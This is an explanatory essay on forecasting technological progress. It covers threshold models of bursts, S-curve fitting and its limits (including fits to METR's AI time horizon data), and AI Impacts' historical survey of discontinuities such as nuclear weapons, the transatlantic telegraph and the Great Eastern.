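The researchers chose the 1.26-fold cutoff to count advances, and nothing in the components changes at that value. A threshold in the system itself would need a different cause.

In Eldredge and Gould's theory, the isolation of a small population triggers the change, but they do not give a critical value at which it begins. In Levinthal's account, customers' minimum requirements can act as a threshold. In the industries Anderson and Tushman studied, the threshold may be the point at which enough firms and customers settle on one design, which would resemble the switch between two stable states in Loch and Huberman's model of adoption.

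M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest that buyers and manufacturers may have an economic threshold. Replacing a component is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the cost of switching, so the smallest worthwhile improvement is

(discount rate + rate at which the benefit fades) × switching cost ÷ yearly value of one unit of improvement

Suppose one unit of improvement is worth $2 a year for each device, and the two rates add up to 25%. Switching to the new component costs $4 per device plus a share of a $100,000 redesign. A manufacturer of 10,000 devices pays $14 per device in total, so the new component has to be at least 1.75 units better. A manufacturer of a million devices pays $4.10 per device, so an improvement of about half a unit is enough. A growing market can therefore make an improvement worth adopting even if the component has not changed.

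This mechanism could explain why old components stay on sale for years after better ones appear, and why improvements might accumulate before anyone uses them. M'Hamdi and Jeong present it as a possibility. They had no data on prices, sales or switching costs to test it.

M'Hamdi and Jeong did test one related idea, that an advance becomes more likely the longer the frontier has gone without one, as would happen if pressure built up during quiet periods until it produced an advance. They found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, but could not distinguish it from chance once they allowed for slow changes in how often advances occurred.

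### Predicting the next burst

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether market conditions help predict an advance. They used 204 capabilities and trained each forecasting model only on years before the one it had to predict. The simpler model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent growth and the time since the last advance. The other model added twenty market indicators, such as the number of competing manufacturers, the spread of specifications and recent advances in related capabilities.

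They scored the forecasts by AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model rated an advance as more likely in a randomly chosen case where one occurred than in a randomly chosen case where none did. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The twenty indicators lowered the AUC by an average of 0.042, so the model misranked about four more pairs in every hundred. It did worse with them in 15 of the 19 test years.

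The larger model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 20% to 30% chance of an advance, one occurred only 10.7% of the time. The worst year was 2009, when the test included only four advances, but the average remained negative with 2009 excluded.

It may still be possible to foresee such advances. Some early models had only 55 examples to learn from, many indicators had missing values, and extra variables can make a model fit accidents in past data. The indicators also left out prices, quantities bought and buyers' needs, which may be the information that matters. But anyone who claims to predict bursts from the state of a market would have to outperform these models on years the forecaster had not yet seen.

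When a field has often stalled and then advanced suddenly, a few years of little progress are weak evidence that it has reached a ceiling. They are equally weak evidence that a breakthrough is due, because this pattern can come from randomly timed inventions, the schedule of product launches or a real threshold. Even if AI has also progressed in bursts, as some researchers claim, a forecaster would need to know which of these causes is responsible before predicting when the next burst will come or how large it will be.

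## S-curves and what they can predict

When a technology stalls, forecasters often try to tell a temporary pause from a ceiling by fitting an S-curve, a curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic function, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst introduced in 1838 for populations that outgrow their resources:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here y is the level at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. The curve is steepest at m, its inflection point, where it switches from bending upwards to bending downwards.

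There are reasons to expect technologies to follow an S-curve. At first, engineers spend heavily on experiments that mostly fail. Once a design works, each improvement leads to others and attracts money. Eventually customers stop paying for further gains, or the gains run into a physical limit. For example, no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt. *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation* (LePoire, 2023) describes the same sequence for organisms that enter a new environment and multiply until they approach the number it can support.

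The consultant Richard Foster, who popularised the technology S-curve in 1986, plotted performance against research effort instead of time. On a plot against time, a growing budget can hide falling returns to effort.

### Performance and adoption

An S-curve can describe how good a technology is or how many people use it. Adoption follows a logistic curve if people take up a product after meeting someone who has it, because growth is then proportional to the share of users multiplied by the share of non-users. Growth slows as non-users run out, and the curve's ceiling cannot exceed 100% of the population.

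Performance has no such obvious ceiling, and it need not follow a logistic curve. Adoption and performance can also level off at different times. Most adults in rich countries had a mobile phone long before phones stopped improving, so a plateau in users is weak evidence that a technology has reached its limits.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at the midpoint. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that start out almost the same.

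| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

If measurements are off by 10% either way, a reading taken at a tenth of the ceiling cannot show which curve is right. The shortfall is obvious at the midpoint, but the curve doesn't reach that point until about three years later.

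In practice the problem is worse, because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential that grows by 95.5% a year stays within 2% of the curve with a ceiling of 100 through year 3. By year 10, the exponential is near 800 and the curve is at 91. Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, and *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) notes that a growth model's parameters can remain uncertain even when its curve closely matches the observed cases.

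Forecasters can also predict too early that growth will level off. The blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve) gives the example of solar power. Official forecasters repeatedly expected installations to level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations made a similar mistake in its projections of falling birth rates. Both trends must flatten eventually, but the forecasters couldn't tell from that alone when it would happen.

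### Stacked curves

When one technology nears its limit, another may take over. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) describes the standard engineering picture, in which each S-curve approaches a natural limit and a new one begins. The envelope, or outer edge, of these curves can keep rising long after any single technology has stopped improving.

The envelope looks smoother when technologies follow one another more closely. Suppose each new technology eventually multiplies performance by ten, and takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. If a successor arrives every four years, the overall growth rate stays within about 14% of its average. If successors arrive every ten years, the growth rate swings between two and a half times its average and about an eighth of it. The long-run trend is exponential in both cases, but growth comes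 in visible bursts only in the second.

A stack of S-curves also needs someone to build the next technology. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft.

### Kurzweil and Modis

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used stacked S-curves to argue that progress will keep accelerating. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he traced computing through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology had limits, but computing power per dollar kept growing at an increasing rate. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, in 2045, a "singularity" in which extremely rapid technological change transforms human life.

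The physicist Theodore Modis came to the opposite conclusion from similar data. In 2002 he combined thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, and treated the shrinking gaps between turning points as a measure of growing complexity. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked.

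Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 can't be checked yet, but some of his earlier ones can. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second and that people would create most text by speech recognition. Consumer graphics cards reached that speed by 2009, but most people still typed their text. The stacked curves were a good guide to hardware but gave no basis for predicting when people would use it in particular ways.

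Modis checked the rival forecasts in 2021. The exponential fit implied five turning points on the scale of nuclear energy or the internet in the previous twenty years, and he counted none. His logistic curve put the next one in the 2030s. This result favours the logistic curve, but it depends on his own judgment of what counts as a turning point. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later. If language models count as a turning point, the logistic curve predicted it too late, and the exponential fit still predicted too many.

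World population provides a test with less room for judgment. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to population estimates for the previous two thousand years, and the curve became infinite in November 2026. It fit those estimates closely, but the forecast still failed. Population left the curve in the early 1970s, as LePoire notes, and is now a little over 8 billion.

### Steps instead of curves

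Individual technologies may not follow S-curves at all. The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis examined performance data for 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004). Their journal article *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) covers 14 technologies in four markets, including desktop printers and display monitors. They argued that earlier support for S-curves came from scattered cases and partly from circular definitions, as when a researcher identifies a new technology by the start of a new S-curve. Sood and Tellis instead defined a technology by the scientific principle it uses, so that laser and inkjet printing count as different technologies, and tracked each one on a main measure of performance, such as printing resolution.

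According to the standard theory, a new technology at first performs worse than the old one, then overtakes it once and stays ahead. In the 2005 data, performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and rival technologies overtook each other several times or never did. A company that mistook a flat period for the ceiling might abandon a technology just before its next improvement. If every company did so, the technology would stop improving and the S-curve would seem confirmed. The S-curve could therefore be a "Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", a possibility raised in the working paper's subtitle.

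The sample is small and leans towards computer equipment. A single measure of performance also misses other progress, so a printer that becomes cheaper and quieter at the same resolution appears not to improve. Some of the steps may reflect when companies launch products, as with M'Hamdi and Jeong's electronic components.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, a follow-up covering 25 technologies in six markets, turned the steps into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The model predicted performance better than two traditional S-shaped models, Bass and Gompertz. Moore's law, which describes regular doubling in computer chips, did not hold for every technology even within one market. When there were more competitors, performance improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. Market information therefore had some predictive value in this model, whereas market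 indicators made M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasts worse.

### How both sides of the takeoff debate use S-curves

People who expect gradual AI progress can point out that every method eventually saturates, and that with many methods at different stages, the bursts and slowdowns average out. This averaging works best when the methods are independent. If they all depend on the same computers or training data, a shortage could slow them all at once, and a new supply could speed them all up.

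The steep middle of the curve, which people who expect a sudden change can point to, is a jump relative to a linear trend but not an exponential one. In the table, the technology with a ceiling of 100 gains about 2 units a year over the first three years and 17 units between years 6 and 7. Against a straight line through the early data, this is a jump of about seven years. But a logistic curve's percentage growth is fastest at the start, so its steep middle does not outpace an exponential trend through the same data.

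A better argument for sudden change is that a fast-improving method can overtake one that improves slowly. Suppose an old method starts at 100 and improves by 5% a year, while a new one starts at 20 and improves by 50% a year.

| Year | Old method | New method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 45 | 110 |
| 4 | 122 | 101 | 122 |
| 5 | 128 | 152 | 152 |
| 6 | 134 | 228 | 228 |
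| 7 | 141 | 342 | 342 |

The methods cross about halfway through year 5, when both are near 125. The best available method's performance then starts growing ten times as fast, so its graph has a sharp corner but no jump. This change in rate can look like a jump in level if measurements are sparse. Someone who measured only in years 4 and 7 would find that three years had brought as much progress as 21 years at the old rate, a discontinuity of 18 years.

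People who tracked only the record would have had no warning of the corner, but anyone who had measured the new method from the beginning could have predicted it. By year 2, the new method was at less than half the old method's level but improving ten times as fast.

### Fitting S-curves to AI time horizons

In 2026 this old dispute resumed over METR's time horizons, the lengths of software tasks that AI models complete half the time. METR had found that these horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months, and reported that an S-curve would put the inflection far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection at 6 June 2025.

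The two results differ partly because the teams measured error differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true value counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes, so the same mistake adds 4 to the squared error for a model with a 4-minute horizon but 6,400 for one with a 160-minute horizon. The latest few models therefore largely determine Ge and colleagues' curve, and over a period as short as a year, many different curves look nearly straight.

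A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates for models released around June 2025 were about 100 minutes at the time, so the implied ceiling is roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That estimate alone was too uncertain to refute the curve, since METR's range ran from under two hours to over 20.

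Later models make the curve much harder to defend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper limit of what METR can measure, where estimates are noisy. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. But raising the curve's ceiling in the same proportion gives only about four and a half hours, which is below the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6.

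Ge and colleagues also proposed a stacked model, in which a system's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from "reasoning", meaning training to work through a problem in steps before answering. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Progress would then level off unless there were another breakthrough of similar size.

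They supported this idea with a theorem about multiplying several S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate falls each time a component saturates, until the last one levels off. Growth slows because the number of components is assumed to be fixed. If researchers keep adding new ones, as in the stack with a successor every four years, growth can continue.

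The stacked model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. At METR's original doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 would have grown to about five hours by June, or nearly seven after adjusting for the new tasks. Mythos Preview's horizon in May was already more than twice the higher figure, so the stacked model's forecast and METR's exponential were both too low. The predicted levelling off after June is harder to check because the best models are now too capable for the test to measure well.

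Other evidence on that period is mixed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on real research work. In that data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Real work is messier than METR's tests, so the slower growth could reflect harder tasks as well as a slowdown.

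Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have a reliable forecast. They wanted to show how fragile such extrapolations are. A separate reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports that point, finding that four growth curves fitted the data about equally well. The exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a faster-than-exponential curve reached it in November 2027, but the curve with a ceiling almost never did.

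Even a perfect fit would not settle what the horizon measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) accepts the exponential trend but finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could also be nearly flat across some range of longer tasks. A model's horizon might then jump or stall while its underlying ability improved steadily.

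For a trend that nobody understands, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In one version, a trend that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives it seven years so far and a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two more. Dating it from the first reasoning models in September 2024 raises that chance to about 50%. The rule therefore cannot show whether AI is on one long curve or a new one. Answering that question requires evidence about particular limits, such as how much computing power developers can buy and whether they can find new training data.

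## Historical cases of technologies that jumped ahead of trend

Bursts and S-curves describe the shape of progress, but not how often a technology leaps far ahead of its own trend. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts searched history for such leaps to estimate how often they happen in technology generally. This base rate was meant as a starting point for judging how likely a large jump is in AI. The researchers worked on the project from 2015 to 2021 and published the main results in April 2020.

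### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of trend by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each technology they investigated, they looked for a metric that it should have affected and that had historical data. They never started or never finished examining about fifty of the suggestions. The study covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, although Grace gives both 37 and 38 as the number of trends in her April 2020 summary.

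To measure a jump, the researchers calculated the average growth over a stretch of earlier data that seemed to follow one pattern. They assumed that growth was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, a gain that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

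The past trend could also change as new data came in. According to AI Impacts, researchers generally treated two surprising records in a row as the start of a faster trend, but did not treat a single one that way.

### Ten large jumps

Ten events produced jumps that were large (at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate) and robust (a clear departure from an established trend).

| Event | Year | Metric | Jump in years |
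|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
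| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

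Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 put some metric at least ten years ahead of its best-guess trend, but the earlier record was too short or noisy for the departure to be clear.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, but these jumps accounted for 14% of total progress, and for 38% among the trends that had at least one.

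The yearly rate depends heavily on how the trends are averaged. The 0.1% figure gives each trend equal weight. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all the trends, the rate was only about 0.02%, even counting jumps of any size, because a few trends include thousands of early years with little data.

AI Impacts had earlier verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and considered them rare. By 2020, these results had convinced Grace that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

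A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had jumped ahead of trend. Penicillin did not push American syphilis deaths abruptly below trend, and they fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin increased the amount of cotton a worker could clean per day by 10 to 25 years' worth of progress, but the earlier data were too poor to establish a robust jump.

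### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. The best value rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder around the year 800 to about 2 in 1942, doubling about every 570 years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500. That is eleven more doublings, or more than 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Leaving out gunpowder or assuming a linear trend still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years.

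Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that critical mass accounts for very little of this jump. Critical mass explains why a single pile of uranium suddenly becomes reactive, but the jump in explosive power came from switching to a far richer source of energy. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, though chemical ones. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until physicists discovered fission in 1938. Even if bombs had strengthened steadily from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

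Grace (2015) compared the energy stored in different materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and the richest chemical source on her list, compressed hydrogen, holds 142. The weakest nuclear source, tritium decay, holds more than 580,000, and uranium fission releases about 80 million. Engineers could not improve explosives gradually across the gap between chemical and nuclear sources, because no material on the list lies within it.

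The first product to use a rich energy source may still be weak, because early versions might use it very badly. Grace thought critical mass did matter here, because a chain reaction that is too feeble produces no nuclear explosion. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the later American Davy Crockett, which had the power of about 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that its power relative to its weight looked much closer to that of other nuclear weapons, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945. If a weak bomb would not have been easier, critical mass may explain why no feeble bombs came first, while the energy gap explains most of the size of the jump.

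The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, around half of which went to enriching uranium by several methods in parallel. Physicists had considered a bomb plausible only since about 1939, so the spending probably brought the weapon forward by years. A smaller budget would mainly have delayed the bomb rather than made it much weaker. Grace regards it as a coincidence that the discovery came just before the largest war in history.

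Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives per unit of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 including development, in 2014 dollars. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500. These figures are rough, and the TNT price excludes the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for every small improvement.

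*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing during World War II and a tenth as much by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 weapons. The post treats a four-year lead in nuclear weapons as enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Commenters disputed this because the United States, though the only nuclear power for four years, had few bombs and only slow aircraft to deliver them. Thus a jump in explosive power per kilogram equal to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate did not bring an equally abrupt change in military power.

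### Crossing the Atlantic by air

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in a modified bomber. The flight took about 16 hours, at an average speed about four times that of the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this hadn't affected the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required.

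In 1903, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. By the time planes had enough range to cross, they were far faster than ships, so all their gains in speed showed up at once in the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing.

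Speed jumped when planes passed a threshold in range. A similar jump could happen in any metric that counts a technology only after it meets a separate requirement. Someone who tracked the speed and range of planes could have predicted the jump.

A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it follows roughly the path of a thrown ball. This links its speed to its range. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance it can travel is

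range = v² ÷ g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, the missile needs a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second. It travels at an angle of 45 degrees at launch, so its horizontal speed is about 3.6 kilometres per second, or 7,000 knots. The previous record-holder in the study, the Lockheed Constellation aircraft of 1945, crossed at 288 knots. Any missile that could barely reach the other side would therefore beat it more than twentyfold.

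In August 1957, the Soviet R-7 became the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) to be tested successfully. Its speed of about 10,000 knots cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

Physics alone did not guarantee a jump, because planes might have reached such speeds before rockets had the range. But rockets were improving faster than planes, and Grace argues that an observer of both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. By the formula, a missile with a range of 400 miles has half the horizontal speed of one that can cross the ocean. Forecasters could therefore have estimated the size of the jump years ahead from missiles that were still too weak to cause it. However, Grace made this argument with hindsight and cites no one who made the forecast at the time.

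### The Great Eastern

Brunel's giant steamship, the Great Eastern, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. AI Impacts used warships because it had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds. Three years before the Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships, so the trend for all ships could not have been much steeper than the trend for warships.

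The jump was nearly as large as it could have been, measured in years ahead of the hyperbolic trend. The simplest hyperbola that reaches infinity in 13 years grows fivefold in roughly the first ten, and even an infinitely large ship would have been only 13 years early.

Neither result is obviously right. A hyperbola fits the earlier data better, but no shipyard could have followed it for much longer. The Great Eastern was also far larger than the market could support. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and they sold it in 1864 after years of losses. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* attributes the jump to both technological innovation and poor financial decisions.

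In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere separately put the Great Eastern's lead at about 40 years. The ship was 211 metres long, and no passenger ship was longer until 1899, 41 years later. His figure is the time later builders took to catch up, while AI Impacts estimated how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce a ship that size.

### Cyrus Field and the telegraph

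In 1864 the ship Great Eastern was reassigned to laying telegraph cables. The American businessman Cyrus West Field led five attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic between 1857 and 1866. One cable worked for about a month in 1858 before failing. The public lost confidence, and Field could not raise enough money to try again until 1864. The next year, the Great Eastern laid more than a thousand miles of cable before it broke. Field formed a new company, and in 1866 the ship laid a cable that lasted.

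Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years, though she bases this on a quick reading. His persistence would have made little difference to the size of the jump, because the first cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend set by ships. If the cable had come ten years later, ships would have been slightly faster and the jump about ten years smaller. One determined person can therefore change when a discontinuity happens without much affecting its size. In the case of the Great Eastern, however, Brunel's decision also determined the size of the jump.

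### Jumps and changes in the growth rate

Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 that had a relatively sharp change in growth rate. In 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are a good example. The record for this temperature had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and the next year a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

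The faster progress that follows a jump does not always last. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, while the previous record in the data was 13 metres. Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The link may also come partly from how the researchers measured jumps. Sparse data can make a change in rate look like a jump in level, as in the earlier example of a new method overtaking an old one. Some of the 14 coincidences may therefore be a single event counted as both a rate change and a jump.

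### Product features and overall performance

Jumps were far more common in measures of product features than in measures of product performance. AI Impacts defines a "feature" as something good to have that is not close to the whole purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is closer to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, 2.0 of them large, while the six performance measures averaged 0.3 each, none of them large.

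Technologies may sometimes jump ahead of trend because a designer can improve one feature at the expense of everything else. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells more than 40 kilometres high. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was accurate enough only for targets the size of a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

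Features are also easier to measure than overall performance, so researchers are more likely to notice jumps in them. Still, the pattern suggests that a sudden gain in one ability of an AI system would be less surprising than a sudden gain in its general usefulness.

### How far to trust the base rate

AI Impacts chose trends because they looked discontinuous, so its sample overstates how common jumps are. The researchers therefore describe 32% as something like an upper bound for technological trends in general. The sample also includes many product features, the kind of metric that jumps most often, which probably raises the figure further.

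Assuming every trend is linear or exponential can also exaggerate jumps, as with the Great Eastern. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The twenty that stayed linear or exponential throughout were about half as likely to have any. The assumed shape also mattered in Sempere's analysis of record times for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend in time saved, but 27.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale.

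Missing data can make the estimate too high or too low. An unrecorded invention makes the next known one look like a leap. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, perhaps because nobody has found records of the gins in between. Requiring a clear earlier trend removes many false jumps of this kind, but it also removes real ones whose history is poorly documented. Other jumps may be missing because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history.

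The trends also overlap, so the 38 trends provide less evidence than 38 independent ones would. The same pyramid counts in three trends for the height of structures, and the Great Eastern counts in two for ship size. Four of the ten large events come from three metrics of speed across the Atlantic. These metrics are especially prone to jumps because a new vehicle can enter the record only once it has the range to cross the ocean. The overlap makes the 32% less certain, and the emphasis on Atlantic crossings probably makes it too high.

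Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events. That confidence applies only to the trends in the sample, not to how well they represent technology as a whole.

### Sempere's list

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies, ranging from aviation to candle making. He took them from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology to avoid selecting technologies because they had jumped. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the possible discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

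Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgment, and he suspected that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. His definition was also looser than AI Impacts'. For example, he counted radar because it improved so quickly with wartime funding, even though engineers went through several versions. But he could include technologies without good numerical data.

Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 big cases would count as large and robust after closer study. That leaves four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. Among technologies with a big jump, the average wait for the first one was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He took this to mean that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The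 agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Sempere's number depends on his guess of one third and AI Impacts' number comes from trends chosen for their jumps.

A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study disputed how Sempere had combined the two sets of results. The 32% is the share of trends with a large, robust jump among cases that had already passed an initial check for promise, while Sempere's list estimates how many technologies would pass such a check. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies he rated as big and found large, robust jumps in three, or about 43%. Multiplying his 24% by that share gives about 10%, so the correction barely changes his answer. Sempere pointed out that the correction rests on very few cases.

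How broadly one defines a technology matters more. The commenter observed that a field such as robotics contains many separate technologies, any of which might jump. If a field has ten independent trends and each has a 3% chance of a large jump during its history, the chance of at least one is 26%. So about a quarter of fields could have had a large jump even if the rate for any particular metric is much lower.

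Another commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging AI risk. With enough research, a historian can find some quantity that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to using the base rate as a measure of surprise or harm, but the rate can still help a forecaster decide how far to trust the trend in a chosen metric.

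At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump within any given twenty years is about 2%, much lower than the chance of one at some point in a technology's history. For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if there is one, about a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. He said he had not made these adjustments in a principled way.

### The two AI trends

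AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no substantial jump in either. The first was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a rating four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. The second was the error rate in a yearly image-labelling contest. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and is famous as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. That trend covered just two years of earlier results, so it was a weak basis for comparison.

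Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies, and both measure narrow tasks. Because jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, even a large one can equal only a few years in a field that already moves quickly.

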